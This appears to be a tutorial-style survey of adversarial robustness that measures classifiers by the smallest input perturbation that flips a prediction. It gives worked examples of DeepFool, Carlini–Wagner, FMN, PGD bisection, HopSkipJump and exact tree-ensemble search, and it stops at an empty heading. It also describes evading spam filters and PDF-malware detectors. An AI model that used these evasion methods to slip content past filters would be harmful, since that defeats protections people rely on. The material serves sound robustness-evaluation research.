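# Measuring the robustness of classifiers and individual inputs by the smallest perturbation that changes a prediction

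## The smallest change that flips a prediction

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail or photographs by what they show. People usually judge a classifier by its clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test inputs it sorts correctly. Robustness is a separate property that describes how much an input can change before the classifier's answer changes. One way to measure it is to find the smallest change to the input that flips the prediction. That change may be too faint for a person to see.

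Such alterations are common. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for them in image-recognition networks and found one for every image they tried. They called the altered images adversarial examples. In one set, the network labelled every altered image "ostrich", though each was nearly indistinguishable from an original it had recognised. A large literature followed on attacks, which are algorithms that search for a change that alters the prediction. The size of the smallest such change can be used to compare whole classifiers or to identify fragile individual predictions.

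### Features, scores and norms

A classifier's input is a list of numbers called features. For a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard test collection, the features are the brightnesses of 784 pixels. A spam filter might have one feature per word, equal to 1 if the email contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. The classifier uses the features to compute a raw score, or logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest logit. The logit margin is the gap between the highest logit and the next highest. With only two classes, a single score is enough, and its sign determines the predicted class.

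The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the top scores tie or, if the classifier has a single score, where that score equals zero. Flipping a prediction means moving the input across this boundary.

A perturbation, written δ, is a list of changes, one per feature, and adding it to the input x gives the perturbed input x + δ. Measuring its size takes a norm, a rule that turns the list of changes into one number. Four are in common use. For δ = (3, −4, 0) they give:

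- ℓ0, the number of features that changed: 2
- ℓ1, the sum of the changes, ignoring signs: 7
- ℓ2, the straight-line length: √(9 + 16) = 5
- ℓ∞, the largest single change: 4

ℓ0 isn't strictly a norm, although it is usually called one. Doubling a perturbation should double its norm, but it doesn't change the number of nonzero entries, which is what ℓ0 counts.

Perturbation sizes measured in different norms aren't comparable. CIFAR-10, another standard collection, holds small colour photographs of 3,072 numbers each. Shifting every number by 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale, gives a perturbation with an ℓ∞ size of about 0.03, an ℓ2 size of about 1.7 and an ℓ1 size of about 96. A robustness figure therefore can't be interpreted without its norm. Whether any of the four norms tracks what a person would call a small change is a separate question.

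### Two questions about a perturbation

A perturbation budget ε sets the largest perturbation allowed. For each input, we can then check whether any perturbation within the budget changes the prediction. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly both without perturbation and under every perturbation within the budget.

Or they can drop the budget and ask how small the smallest successful perturbation is. The answer is now a length, the true distance of the input x under the classifier f:

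d(x; f) = inf{‖δ‖ : f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)}

Here f(x) is the predicted class, and inf, the infimum, is the greatest lower bound on the sizes of the perturbations that change the prediction. It equals the minimum unless there is no smallest such perturbation, which can happen when an input must move past the decision boundary, by however little, before its prediction changes. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) count an input that reaches the boundary as flipped and use a minimum. If no perturbation changes the prediction, the distance is infinite. A classifier that returns the same class for every input is therefore maximally robust by this measure, even though it is useless.

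The distance gives more information than whether a prediction can be changed within one budget. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, express it equivalently as the largest ε for which the prediction stays the same throughout the ball of radius ε around the input. The distance therefore determines whether the input passes at any budget. A test at a single budget loses much of this information. Suppose four correctly classified inputs have ℓ∞ distances 0.002, 0.030, 0.033 and 0.300. At a budget of 8/255, about 0.031, the first two fail and the others pass. The test groups 0.030 with 0.002 and 0.033 with 0.300, even though the middle two distances are nearly equal.

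Computing the exact distance is generally infeasible for deep networks, so researchers use attacks. A fixed-budget attack looks for any successful perturbation up to a given size. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest one, and the size of the one it finds is the estimated distance. This estimate can be larger than the true distance but never smaller. Robust accuracy measured with attacks can likewise be too high, because an attack can fail even when a successful perturbation exists.

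Estimated distances and robust accuracy at a fixed budget can agree closely. Ngnawé and colleagues estimated ℓ∞ distances for the 10,000 test images in each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using networks, most of them trained to resist attack. They compared the share of correctly classified images with an estimated distance above 8/255 to the robust accuracy measured with a separate set of attacks at that budget. The average gap was 1.3 on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100, evidently in percentage points. Both methods search for perturbations, however, so they could miss the same ones.

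### A changed answer or a wrong one

The definition above compares the new prediction with the old one and ignores whether the old one was right. Fawzi and colleagues chose this version deliberately: their measure depends on the classifier and the inputs, and the true labels never enter. The common variant asks for a wrong answer instead. With y as the true label of x, it is

d(x, y; f) = inf{‖δ‖ : f(x + δ) ≠ y}

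The changed-answer and wrong-answer distances are identical on an input that the classifier gets right. On an input that it gets wrong, the wrong-answer distance is zero, because the input is already misclassified without any perturbation. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs whose wrong-answer distance exceeds the budget, so at a budget of zero it equals clean accuracy. The average changed-answer distance is always at least as large as the average wrong-answer distance, as Fawzi and colleagues point out when comparing their definition with that of Szegedy and colleagues. Comparing averages from different papers is therefore risky when the classifiers make many mistakes, because the papers may use different versions. The term "true distance" refers to the changed-answer version.

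Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, add a third version and argue that it should be the default. Both versions so far assume that x + δ has the same true label as x. If the perturbation can change the true label, the proper target is a perturbed input whose predicted label differs from its own true label.

Their test case is a simple kind of rule that outputs yes when every feature on a certain list is on. Suppose the true rule lists 3 features and the classifier has learned a list of 20 that includes those 3. When every feature is off, both output no. Flipping the classifier's output from there takes 20 changes, which looks very robust. But switching on just the 3 features in the true rule changes the correct answer to yes while the classifier still outputs no, so it makes a mistake at distance 3.

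The objection is sound as a matter of definition, but it is hard to apply in practice because labels for the perturbed points usually don't exist, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes. Diochnos and colleagues grant that all three definitions coincide when the classifier labels the original input correctly and the perturbations are too small to change the true label. The assumption that the true label stays the same is fair for faint changes to photographs. It becomes less reasonable as the distances grow, which is a problem because a robust classifier is supposed to have large distances.

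### The linear case, worked exactly

Linear classifiers allow an exact calculation of the smallest change that flips a prediction. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a score, w·x + b, and predicts the class from the score's sign. Its decision boundary is a straight line when there are two features and a plane when there are more.

To reach it from x, a perturbation has to cancel the score, so it must satisfy w·δ = −(w·x + b). How much can a perturbation of a given size change the score? At most its size times the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖\*, which is the largest value that w·v can take when v has size 1. (This is Hölder's inequality.) So any δ that reaches the boundary has a size of at least |w·x + b| / ‖w‖\*. Pointing δ in the most efficient direction achieves exactly that, and hence

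d(x; f) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖\*

The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, while ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are duals of each other. The closed form for projecting a point onto a plane under any norm predates the interest in adversarial examples. Mangasarian (1997) used it in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, aiming to fit better separating planes.

For w = (3, 4), b = −5 and the input x = (3, 2), the score is 9 + 8 − 5 = 12.

| Norm for δ | Dual norm of w | Distance | Nearest boundary point |
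|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 5 | 12/5 = 2.4 | (1.56, 0.08) |
| ℓ∞ | 7 | 12/7 ≈ 1.71 | (1.29, 0.29) |
| ℓ1 | 4 | 12/4 = 3 | (3, −1) |

The direction of the smallest change depends on the norm. Under ℓ2, the input moves at a right angle to the boundary. Under ℓ∞, every feature moves by the same amount, each in whichever direction lowers the score. Under ℓ1, only the feature with the largest weight changes. The formula doesn't cover ℓ0, but changing one feature is enough.

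Real features often have limits, which can increase the distance to the boundary. Suppose neither feature in the example can be negative, as with pixel brightness. The nearest boundary point in ℓ1, (3, −1), is then not allowed, and the best alternative lowers the second feature to 0 and the first by 4/3, for a total of about 3.33. The ℓ0 distance rises from 1 to 2, because changing either feature alone can no longer bring the score to zero. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances stay the same, because their nearest boundary points already satisfy the limits.

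Multiplying w and b by 10 raises the score from 12 to 120. It also raises the dual norm of w from 5 to 50, so the ℓ2 distance is still 120/50 = 2.4, and the boundary doesn't move. A raw score on its own therefore doesn't measure robustness.

With more than two classes, each rival class has its own boundary, and the distance is measured to the nearest one. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) compute the distance to each boundary by dividing the gap between the rival's logit and the top logit by the dual norm of the difference between the two classes' weights. The runner-up has the smallest logit gap, but its boundary need not be the nearest. If its logit trails by 2 and the weight difference has dual norm 1, its boundary is 2 away. A third class that trails by 3, with a weight difference of dual norm 3, has a boundary only 1 away.

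Fawzi and colleagues use the linear formula to show how a classifier can have perfect accuracy and almost no robustness. Their toy images contain one bright line each, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other, and every pixel is also slightly brighter in the vertical class and slightly darker in the horizontal one. A linear classifier that adds up the pixels sorts every image correctly. For a 5 × 5 image with an offset of 0.01 per pixel, its ℓ2 distance is 0.05, and the perturbation that flips a vertical image darkens each pixel by 0.01, too small a change to notice. Turning the vertical line into a horizontal one takes a perturbation of about 2.8. On 2 × 2 images they also built a quadratic classifier, which can multiply pixels together, and its smallest flip does alter the direction of the line. The two classifiers have the same accuracy on clean images, but the distance distinguishes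 them.

### A distance belongs to a pair

The same input has different distances under different classifiers, and the same classifier has different distances on different inputs. Put a second linear classifier, B, beside the one from the example, now A, and add a second input. The ℓ2 distances are:

| Input | A: w = (3, 4), b = −5 | B: w = (1, 0), b = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 2.4 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0.4 | 1 |

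The numbers in a column describe one classifier, and a summary of them, such as the average, can be used to compare classifiers A and B. Support vector machines, an older family of classifiers, use a different summary, the margin, which for a linear classifier is the smallest distance over the training points.

The numbers in a row describe an input. A has the larger average, 1.4 against 1, but its prediction on (1, 1) is the more fragile, so neither reading can replace the other.

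The choice of definition also matters here. A classifies (1, 1) as positive and B classifies it as negative, so one of them must be wrong. If the true label is positive, B's wrong-answer distance on that input is 0 and its average falls from 1 to 0.5.

### Spam filters, malware and neural networks

The idea began with people trying to get past filters. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, imagined a filter that blocks a spammer's ideal email, the one with the best sales pitch. Every change to the email makes the pitch a little worse, and deleting the product's name hurts it more than deleting most other words. They treated this harm as the cost of the altered message, and defined the minimal adversarial cost as the lowest cost of any message that the filter lets through. When cost is a weighted sum of absolute changes, the minimal cost is a distance under a weighted ℓ1 norm.

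Lowd and Meek's best attack on a linear filter with continuous features changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost per unit. In the worked example, with equal costs, that is the second feature, and the attack has a total cost of 3. If the second feature's cost per unit doubles, changing the first feature is better, at a total cost of 4. Their spammer didn't know the filter's weights and could only submit messages to see which got through. They proved that a manageable number of these queries would get the spammer as close to the minimal cost as desired. For features that are either on or off, with equal costs, they proved only that the spammer would get within a factor of two of the minimal cost.

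*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) extended evasion to classifiers with curved boundaries, including neural networks, and tested it on detectors of malicious PDF files. The attacker looks for the lowest possible score within a maximum distance of the original file. The attack doesn't stop at the decision boundary because a defender can easily defeat a sample that only just crosses it by shifting the decision threshold slightly.

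Moving well past the decision boundary is good advice for an attacker, but it matters less when the smallest perturbation is used as a measurement, because the aim is then to locate the boundary. Biggio and colleagues also held that the distance measure should reflect the attacker's effort, which varies by application. For instance, removing content from a PDF isn't feasible, so their attacker may only add it.

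In the same year, Szegedy and colleagues studied the smallest perturbation for deep image networks. They looked for the perturbation with the smallest ℓ2 norm that makes the network output a chosen label while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. The smallest of these norms over all the other labels is the exact distance to the nearest valid image with a different prediction. They called the exact computation hard and used an approximation.

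On MNIST, they reported the average size of the perturbations that reduced each classifier's training accuracy to zero, measured as root-mean-square change per pixel (for these images, the ℓ2 length divided by 28). For a lightly regularised linear classifier with 7.4% test error, the average was 0.062. For a network with two hidden layers and only 1.64% test error, it was 0.058, so the far more accurate classifier was no harder to fool. The most robust of their six classifiers, at 0.14, was a linear one regularised so strongly that it misclassified a fifth of the test digits.

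Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice the size of the tailored perturbations, caused the same network no errors on the training images. Fawzi and colleagues later explained this for linear classifiers. Random noise lies almost entirely in directions that don't affect the score, so to change a prediction it has to be larger than the smallest perturbation by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of features. That factor is large for images, so a test with random noise gives very little information about how close the boundary is, and finding the boundary takes a directed search.

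## Searching for the smallest perturbation

The distance formula for a linear classifier relies on the weights being the same everywhere. In a deep network, how much one pixel matters depends on the values of the others, so the decision boundary bends and no general formula gives the nearest point on it. Attacks instead use the gradient, which lists how fast the score changes as each feature changes. A linear classifier's gradient is w at every input, but a network's gradient describes the score only near the input where it was computed, so attacks compute it, move, and compute it again.

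A second difficulty is that the prediction either changes or doesn't, which leaves no slope to follow. According to *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of more than 100 attack implementations, this is why gradient descent can't solve the problem directly. Attack designers replace the requirement that the prediction change with a quantity that varies smoothly, usually the gap between two logits. Their attacks differ mainly in how they balance closing that gap against keeping the perturbation small.

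Any method's result is an upper bound on the true distance, which can't exceed the size of any perturbation that flips the prediction. If an attack finds one of size 0.5, the true distance is at most 0.5. Anyone can check this by running the classifier on the perturbed input and measuring the perturbation, but the check doesn't show how much smaller the true distance might be. If a second attack finds a perturbation of size 0.4, the estimate drops to 0.4. More attacks or steps can lower it further but never raise it, provided the program keeps the best perturbation it has found. Cinà and colleagues note that many implementations return the last one, so their benchmark stores the best one itself.

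### DeepFool step by step

DeepFool, the 2015 attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, applies the linear formula repeatedly. For a classifier with a single score f(x), each round has two steps:

1. Linearise. Compute the score and its gradient ∇f(x) at the current point, and treat the classifier as a linear one with that score and those weights.
2. Jump to the nearest point on the boundary of this linear stand-in. Under ℓ2, the jump is −f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖² times ∇f(x), and its length is |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖.

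The rounds continue until the sign of the score changes, and the perturbation is the sum of the jumps. The points often approach the boundary without crossing it, so DeepFool multiplies the sum by 1.02 to push the input across.

Consider f(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 1, which is positive outside a circle of radius 1 and negative inside it. The boundary point nearest the input (2, 0) is (1, 0), so the true distance to the boundary is 1 and the second coordinate stays at 0.

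| Jumps made | First coordinate | Score | Size of gradient | Next jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.5625 | 2.5 | 0.225 |
| 2 | 1.025 | 0.0506 | 2.05 | 0.0247 |
| 3 | 1.0003 | 0.0006 | 2.0006 | 0.0003 |

After three jumps the total is 0.9997 and the point is still just outside the circle. Multiplying the total by 1.02 moves the point inside, to 0.98, so the estimated distance is about 1.02. After only two jumps the total is 0.975, and the same overshoot would leave the point outside, at 1.0055.

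The circle is an easy case because the gradient at every point along the way lies on the line to the nearest boundary point. If the boundary is instead the ellipse x₁² + 4x₂² = 4 and the starting point is (2, 2), DeepFool's jumps follow a slightly curved path. They reach the boundary near (1.57, 0.62), which is 1.446 from the start even before the overshoot. The nearest boundary point is near (1.39, 0.72), 1.419 from the start. Each jump takes the shortest route from the current point, but the jumps together need not take the shortest route from the original input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the method is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

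Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, measured how far DeepFool's perturbations can be from the best direction. The smallest ℓ2 perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, so the cosine of the angle between it and the gradient at that point is 1. For CIFAR-10 networks, the cosine for DeepFool's perturbations was 0.89 on the small LeNet but 0.14 on ResNet-18, a much deeper network. The perturbations were also too long, and on ResNet-18 the researchers could shrink them by roughly a tenth before the share of flipped images fell sharply.

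SuperDeepFool fixes this by adding one operation to DeepFool. Once DeepFool has reached the boundary, SuperDeepFool keeps only the part of the perturbation that lies along the gradient at the boundary point, adds that part to the original input, and restarts DeepFool from the result. In the ellipse example, successive passes reach the boundary at distances of 1.446, 1.433 and 1.425, approaching the true minimum of 1.419. On ResNet-18, the correction raised the cosine to 0.72.

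### Several classes

With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary with each other class using the linear multi-class formula, with differences in gradients in place of differences in weights. It moves the input to the nearest estimated boundary, then recomputes all the estimates. The class with the nearest boundary can change between rounds, and the attack stops as soon as the classifier predicts any class other than the original. Each round requires a gradient for every class under consideration, so the computation grows with the number of classes considered.

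Other norms require only the matching dual norm and direction of movement, as in the linear case.

### DeepFool against the fast gradient sign method

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method, a faster, one-step attack. It computes the gradient of the training loss, which measures how badly the network predicts the true label, and uses only the signs to move every pixel by the same amount ε in the direction that increases the loss. The method has no rule for choosing ε, so the researchers used the smallest value that made the network misclassify 90% of the images.

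They tested two networks on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each image they divided the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation by the ℓ2 norm of the image, then averaged this ratio over the test images.

| Network | Images | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| Fully connected | MNIST | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 |
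| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.13 |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 |

DeepFool's perturbations were between 3.5 and 25 times smaller. On GoogLeNet, the perturbations that changed the prediction had, on average, about one five-hundredth the norm of the image.

The comparison overstates the gap somewhat. A single ε for all images gives easily flipped images the same large perturbation as images that are hard to flip. Changing every pixel also makes the perturbation's ℓ2 norm large. Repeating the test under ℓ∞ on the four smaller networks reduced DeepFool's advantage to a factor of about two to three.

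On ImageNet, CaffeNet is more robust than GoogLeNet by DeepFool's estimates but less robust by those of the fast gradient sign method. A search that finds perturbations larger than necessary can therefore reverse the ranking of two classifiers as well as overstate their robustness.

DeepFool also found slightly smaller perturbations than the search that Szegedy and colleagues had used. On the MNIST LeNet, the average perturbation was 0.20 for DeepFool and 0.25 for the earlier search. DeepFool took 110 milliseconds per image, while the earlier search took more than four seconds on the same laptop.

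### Penalties, shrinking radii and projections

The attacks that followed, between 2016 and 2021, found smaller perturbations in different ways. Carlini and Wagner's attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), puts both aims into one quantity and minimises it:

‖δ‖² + c · max(gap, 0)

The norm is ℓ2, and the gap is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of a chosen target class. The second term, weighted by c, penalizes perturbations that don't yet reach the target class. Szegedy and colleagues had used a similar sum with the ordinary training loss as the penalty. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains the advantage of the logit gap: the penalty drops to zero once the target class has the highest logit. After that, the attack only shrinks the perturbation.

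For the circle, the attack minimises (x₁ − 2)² + c · max(x₁² − 1, 0) along the horizontal axis. With c = 0.5, the minimum is at x₁ = 1.33, still outside the circle, so the penalty is too weak to flip the prediction. For c ≥ 1, the minimum is at x₁ = 1, on the boundary. A very large c would be correct in principle, but the penalty would dominate every gradient step and make the search jump back and forth across the boundary. The attack therefore runs repeatedly to find a small c that still flips the prediction.

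DDN, short for Decoupled Direction and Norm (2019), avoids the weight. Each iteration takes a gradient step to improve the perturbation's direction, rescales the perturbation to the current ℓ2 radius, and checks the prediction. The radius shrinks if the prediction has flipped and grows otherwise. The Fast Minimum-Norm attack, or FMN (2021), extended the idea to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

Suppose such an attack on the circle starts with the linear estimate of the distance, 3/4 = 0.75, and changes the radius by 10% each time. It fails at 0.75, 0.825, 0.908 and 0.998, then succeeds at 1.098. The radius shrinks to 0.988, where the attack fails, then grows to 1.087, where the attack succeeds again. With a fixed 10% change, the radius keeps crossing the true distance in steps of about 0.1. FMN therefore makes the changes smaller during the run and returns the smallest successful perturbation.

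Like DeepFool, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB, 2020) linearises the decision boundary, projects the current image onto it, and needs no penalty weight. FAB computes the projection within the allowed pixel range, so the new point is always a valid image. It also projects the original image onto the same linearised boundary and moves to a weighted average of the two projections, which pulls the search back towards the original. Each time it finds an image that changes the prediction, FAB moves part of the way back to the original and continues from there.

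### Getting a distance from a fixed-budget attack

Some of the strongest attacks work with a fixed budget ε. The basic one is projected gradient descent (PGD). It takes repeated gradient steps that increase the loss and, whenever the perturbation exceeds ε, brings it back to the nearest perturbation of the allowed size. Auto-PGD (APGD) adjusts its step size as it runs. Neither is designed to find a perturbation smaller than ε.

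To estimate the smallest perturbation with such an attack, researchers run it at several budgets. Cinà and colleagues start with a budget of 1/255 for ℓ∞ and 1 for ℓ2. They double the budget after each failure or halve it after each success, until one budget has failed and one has worked. Then they bisect, trying the midpoint between the two and replacing whichever end has the same outcome.

Suppose an attack under ℓ∞ fails at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, then succeeds at 8/255. With ten runs per image, as in *AttackBench*, six remain for a binary search between 4/255 and 8/255. Each run halves the interval, so its width shrinks from 4/255 to a sixteenth of one brightness step (1/255). The smallest successful perturbation is the estimate.

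Bisection assumes that if an attack fails at some budget, no perturbation within that budget changes the prediction. If none does, then none within a smaller budget does either, but an attack can fail to find a perturbation that exists. If that happens at 6/255, bisection rules out everything below 6/255 and spends the remaining runs between 6/255 and 8/255. The resulting estimate is still a valid upper bound on the size of the smallest perturbation, but it is loose even though it looks precise.

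The ten runs also share one computational budget, so each run gets only a tenth of the steps. Even so, Cinà and colleagues found that APGD combined with this search was competitive with most attacks designed to minimise the norm.

### The attacks in use in 2025 and 2026

DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack are now used mainly as baselines, and FAB is still used as one of the four parts of AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for testing robustness at a fixed budget. For estimating distances, *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) assembles a pool of seven minimum-norm attacks: DDN, FMN, PDPGD, its simpler ℓ2 relative PDGD, ALMA, σ-zero and a new version of APGD. The mixes it recommends leave out DDN.

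Like Carlini and Wagner's attack, the augmented Lagrangian attack ALMA uses a penalty, but it adjusts the penalty's weight during a single run. The weight rises while the input keeps its original prediction and falls after the prediction flips, so the attack doesn't have to restart for each new value of c. Scionis and colleagues use ALMA for the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms.

PDPGD, or primal-dual proximal gradient descent, also updates the perturbation and the weight together. The "proximal" part handles the norm separately from the logit gap, using a formula suited to the norm to shrink the perturbation after a gradient step that closes the gap. For ℓ1, the formula reduces the size of every change by a fixed amount and sets any smaller change to zero. With an amount of 0.05, the perturbation (0.50, −0.03, 0.20) becomes (0.45, 0, 0.15). This produces perturbations that change few features, which plain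 gradient steps rarely do. PDPGD handles all four norms.

σ-zero, first published in 2024, works only with ℓ0. Counting changed features gives no useful gradient, because a change of 0.01 counts the same as a change of 0.5. σ-zero replaces the count with a smooth approximation, the sum of δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ) over the features, where σ is a small constant. With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. Gradient steps can then push small changes towards zero. A threshold removes those that remain below it, and the threshold rises after a success and falls after a failure.

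APGDmin, the new version of APGD, covers ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. It keeps APGD's steps but uses FMN's moving radius instead of a fixed budget, starting from the linear estimate of the distance, so one run replaces the whole bisection. At set points in the run, APGDmin halves its step size and returns to the best perturbation so far.

Scionis and colleagues also restart most of the attacks from five random perturbations. They aim each attack at the nine most likely wrong classes in turn, counting any change of prediction as a success. Aiming at a class only changes the path of the search, so the size of every successful perturbation is still an upper bound on the size of the smallest one.

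### Counting the cost

Researchers measure how much computation an attack uses in queries, usually counting each forward pass through the model, which computes the logits, and each backward pass, which computes a gradient. Counting iterations would be misleading because, as Cinà and colleagues point out, some attacks use two queries per iteration while others restart or run searches inside each iteration. Their benchmark wraps the model in a counter and limits every attack to 2,000 queries per image. Past the limit, the wrapper returns correct predictions and zero gradients, which give the attack no useful information, so the benchmark can enforce the limit without changing the attack's code.

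Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues counted the gradients that attacks used on a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training. DeepFool needed 14 per image and found a median ℓ2 distance of 0.26. ALMA needed 100 and found 0.10. Carlini and Wagner's attack used 90,000 and found 0.12. SuperDeepFool found 0.09 with 25 gradients, but Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues invented it, and Cinà and colleagues warn that new attacks often win comparisons set up by their proposers.

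On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, an attack that computes 100 gradients per image needs a million in total, and one that computes 90,000 per image needs 900 million. The number of gradients can also grow with the number of classes. On MNIST, which has ten classes, 1,000 iterations of FAB took 10,000 gradients, ten times as many as the same number of iterations of ALMA, DDN or FMN.

Scionis and colleagues allow 1,000 queries per run. With nine targeted runs and five restarts in addition to the first run, one attack can use 15,000 queries on one image, and they restrict their tests to 1,000 images per dataset. They also found that some attacks gain little after 100 or 200 queries, so giving every attack an equal share would waste part of the budget. A search with any budget gives a valid upper bound on the smallest perturbation, but the bound may be loose if the budget is small. Two estimated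 distances are hard to compare if one search used far more queries than the other.

### Searching without gradients

All of these attacks need gradients, which an outsider who can only send inputs to a model and read its answers doesn't have. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) calls this situation black-box. Some models have no useful gradients even for their owner, either because their output changes in sudden steps or because of gradient masking, which makes the gradients useless without removing the nearby perturbations that change the prediction. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool of attacks can't evaluate such models faithfully and suggest adding black-box attacks.

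Decision-based attacks use only the predicted class. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) describes one such attack, the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image that the model already classifies differently from the original, such as the original plus heavy noise. The attack then takes random steps that bring the image closer to the original while keeping the prediction different.

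HopSkipJump, published by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright in 2020, replaces most of the random walk with an estimate of the gradient. It repeats three steps:

1. Bisect along the straight line between the original input and a point with a different prediction, to find where the prediction changes.
2. From that boundary point, try many small random changes and record which of them give the different prediction. Adding up the changes that do and subtracting those that don't gives an approximate direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing away from the original class.
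3. Move in that direction, then bisect back towards the original.

In the circle example, suppose the first bisection ends at (0.6, 0.8), which is 1.61 from the input (2, 0). A step of 0.5 at right angles to the boundary, towards the centre of the circle, leads to (0.3, 0.4). Bisecting between that point and (2, 0) gives a boundary point near (0.97, 0.24), which is 1.06 from the input. The true distance is 1, so one round has removed most of the excess.

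Step 2 needs many queries to roughly estimate the gradient of a network with thousands of features, whereas one backward pass computes it directly. When the attack targets a remote service, each query takes time and may cost money, so *GRAPE* (2026) compares black-box attacks by the number of queries they make before their first success and by their success rate within a fixed number of queries.

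### An exact answer for tree ensembles

A decision tree puts an input through a series of tests, such as whether a feature is below 3, and ends in a leaf that holds a value. A tree ensemble adds up the values from many trees, and the sign of the sum gives the class. The sum is constant between thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide an attack. But the same structure makes it possible to calculate the smallest perturbation exactly.

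Take three trees with one test each:

- Tree 1 gives −2 if x₁ < 3, and +1 otherwise.
- Tree 2 gives −1.5 if x₂ < 1, and +1 otherwise.
- Tree 3 gives −1 if x₁ < 4.5, and +1 otherwise.

The thresholds cut the plane into six rectangles, each with a single score. The input (5, 2) scores +3. The table gives each rectangle's score and, if the score is negative, its ℓ2 distance from the input.

| | x₂ ≥ 1 | x₂ < 1 |
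|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≥ 4.5 | +3 (the input) | +0.5 |
| 3 ≤ x₁ < 4.5 | +1 | −1.5, distance 1.12 |
| x₁ < 3 | −2, distance 2 | −4.5, distance 2.24 |

The true distance is 1.12, the distance to the nearest rectangle with a negative score. Reaching that rectangle takes a small drop in both features, and neither drop alone would flip the prediction. Under ℓ0, the smallest perturbation lowers only x₁, to below 3.

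With hundreds of trees, there are too many regions to list. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph avoided listing them in 2016 by writing the search as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each test in each tree gets a variable that is 1 if the perturbed input passes it and 0 if it fails. Linear constraints ensure that each tree ends in exactly one leaf, that tests on the same feature agree (an input with x₁ below 3 must also have x₁ below 4.5), and that the total score has the opposite sign to the original input's score. Existing solvers then minimise the size of the perturbation, discarding whole groups of combinations that can't beat the best one so far. When the solver finishes, it has proved that no smaller perturbation changes the prediction.

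On a digit-recognition task, Kantchelian and colleagues found that the two main kinds of tree ensemble, boosted trees and random forests, were both very easy to fool. They also proved that the underlying problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every ensemble, and the solver's running time can grow steeply with the number of trees. For larger ensembles, they offered a faster search that changes a few features at a time. Like the attacks on neural networks, it gives only an upper bound on the size of the smallest perturbation.

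## Why a search can overstate robustness

An estimated distance doesn't show how far above the true distance it lies. It is tempting to go from "the attack found no smaller perturbation" to "no smaller perturbation exists", but that step relies on several premises:

- The gradients describe how the classifier's scores really change.
- Following them leads to the nearest part of the decision boundary and not to a farther one.
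- The search had enough steps and starting points to get there.
- The attack reduced a suitable quantity, on the actual classifier.
- The program returned the smallest successful perturbation it found.

Each of these can fail without any visible sign in the result.

### A correct gradient and a wrong distance

Suppose a classifier has one feature, x, and its score is x + 3 up to x = 0.5 and 7(1 − x) above that. The score is positive between −3 and 1, so the prediction flips at those two points. For the input 0, the true distance to the nearest flip is 1.

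The score at 0 is 3 and its gradient is 1, so the score falls towards the left. DeepFool jumps 3/1 = 3 to the left, lands on the boundary at −3 and returns a distance of 3. PGD with a budget of 1.5 moves left to −1.5, where the score is still 1.5, and fails, although a perturbation of +1 would have reached the nearer boundary. Both methods miss that boundary because they only follow the gradient towards lower scores, and the score on the way there first rises from 3 to 3.5. This happens even though the gradient is exact, the search runs to its end and the code has no bug.

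Random starting points make the search less likely to miss the nearest boundary. If PGD starts at a uniformly random point between −1.5 and 1.5, it starts to the right of 0.5 a third of the time, and from there the gradient leads to the flip at +1. One random start misses that flip with probability 2/3, and five independent starts all miss it about 13% of the time. For a real network, nobody knows in advance what share of starting points leads to the nearest boundary, so no particular number of restarts is enough to be sure of finding it.

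### Gradient masking

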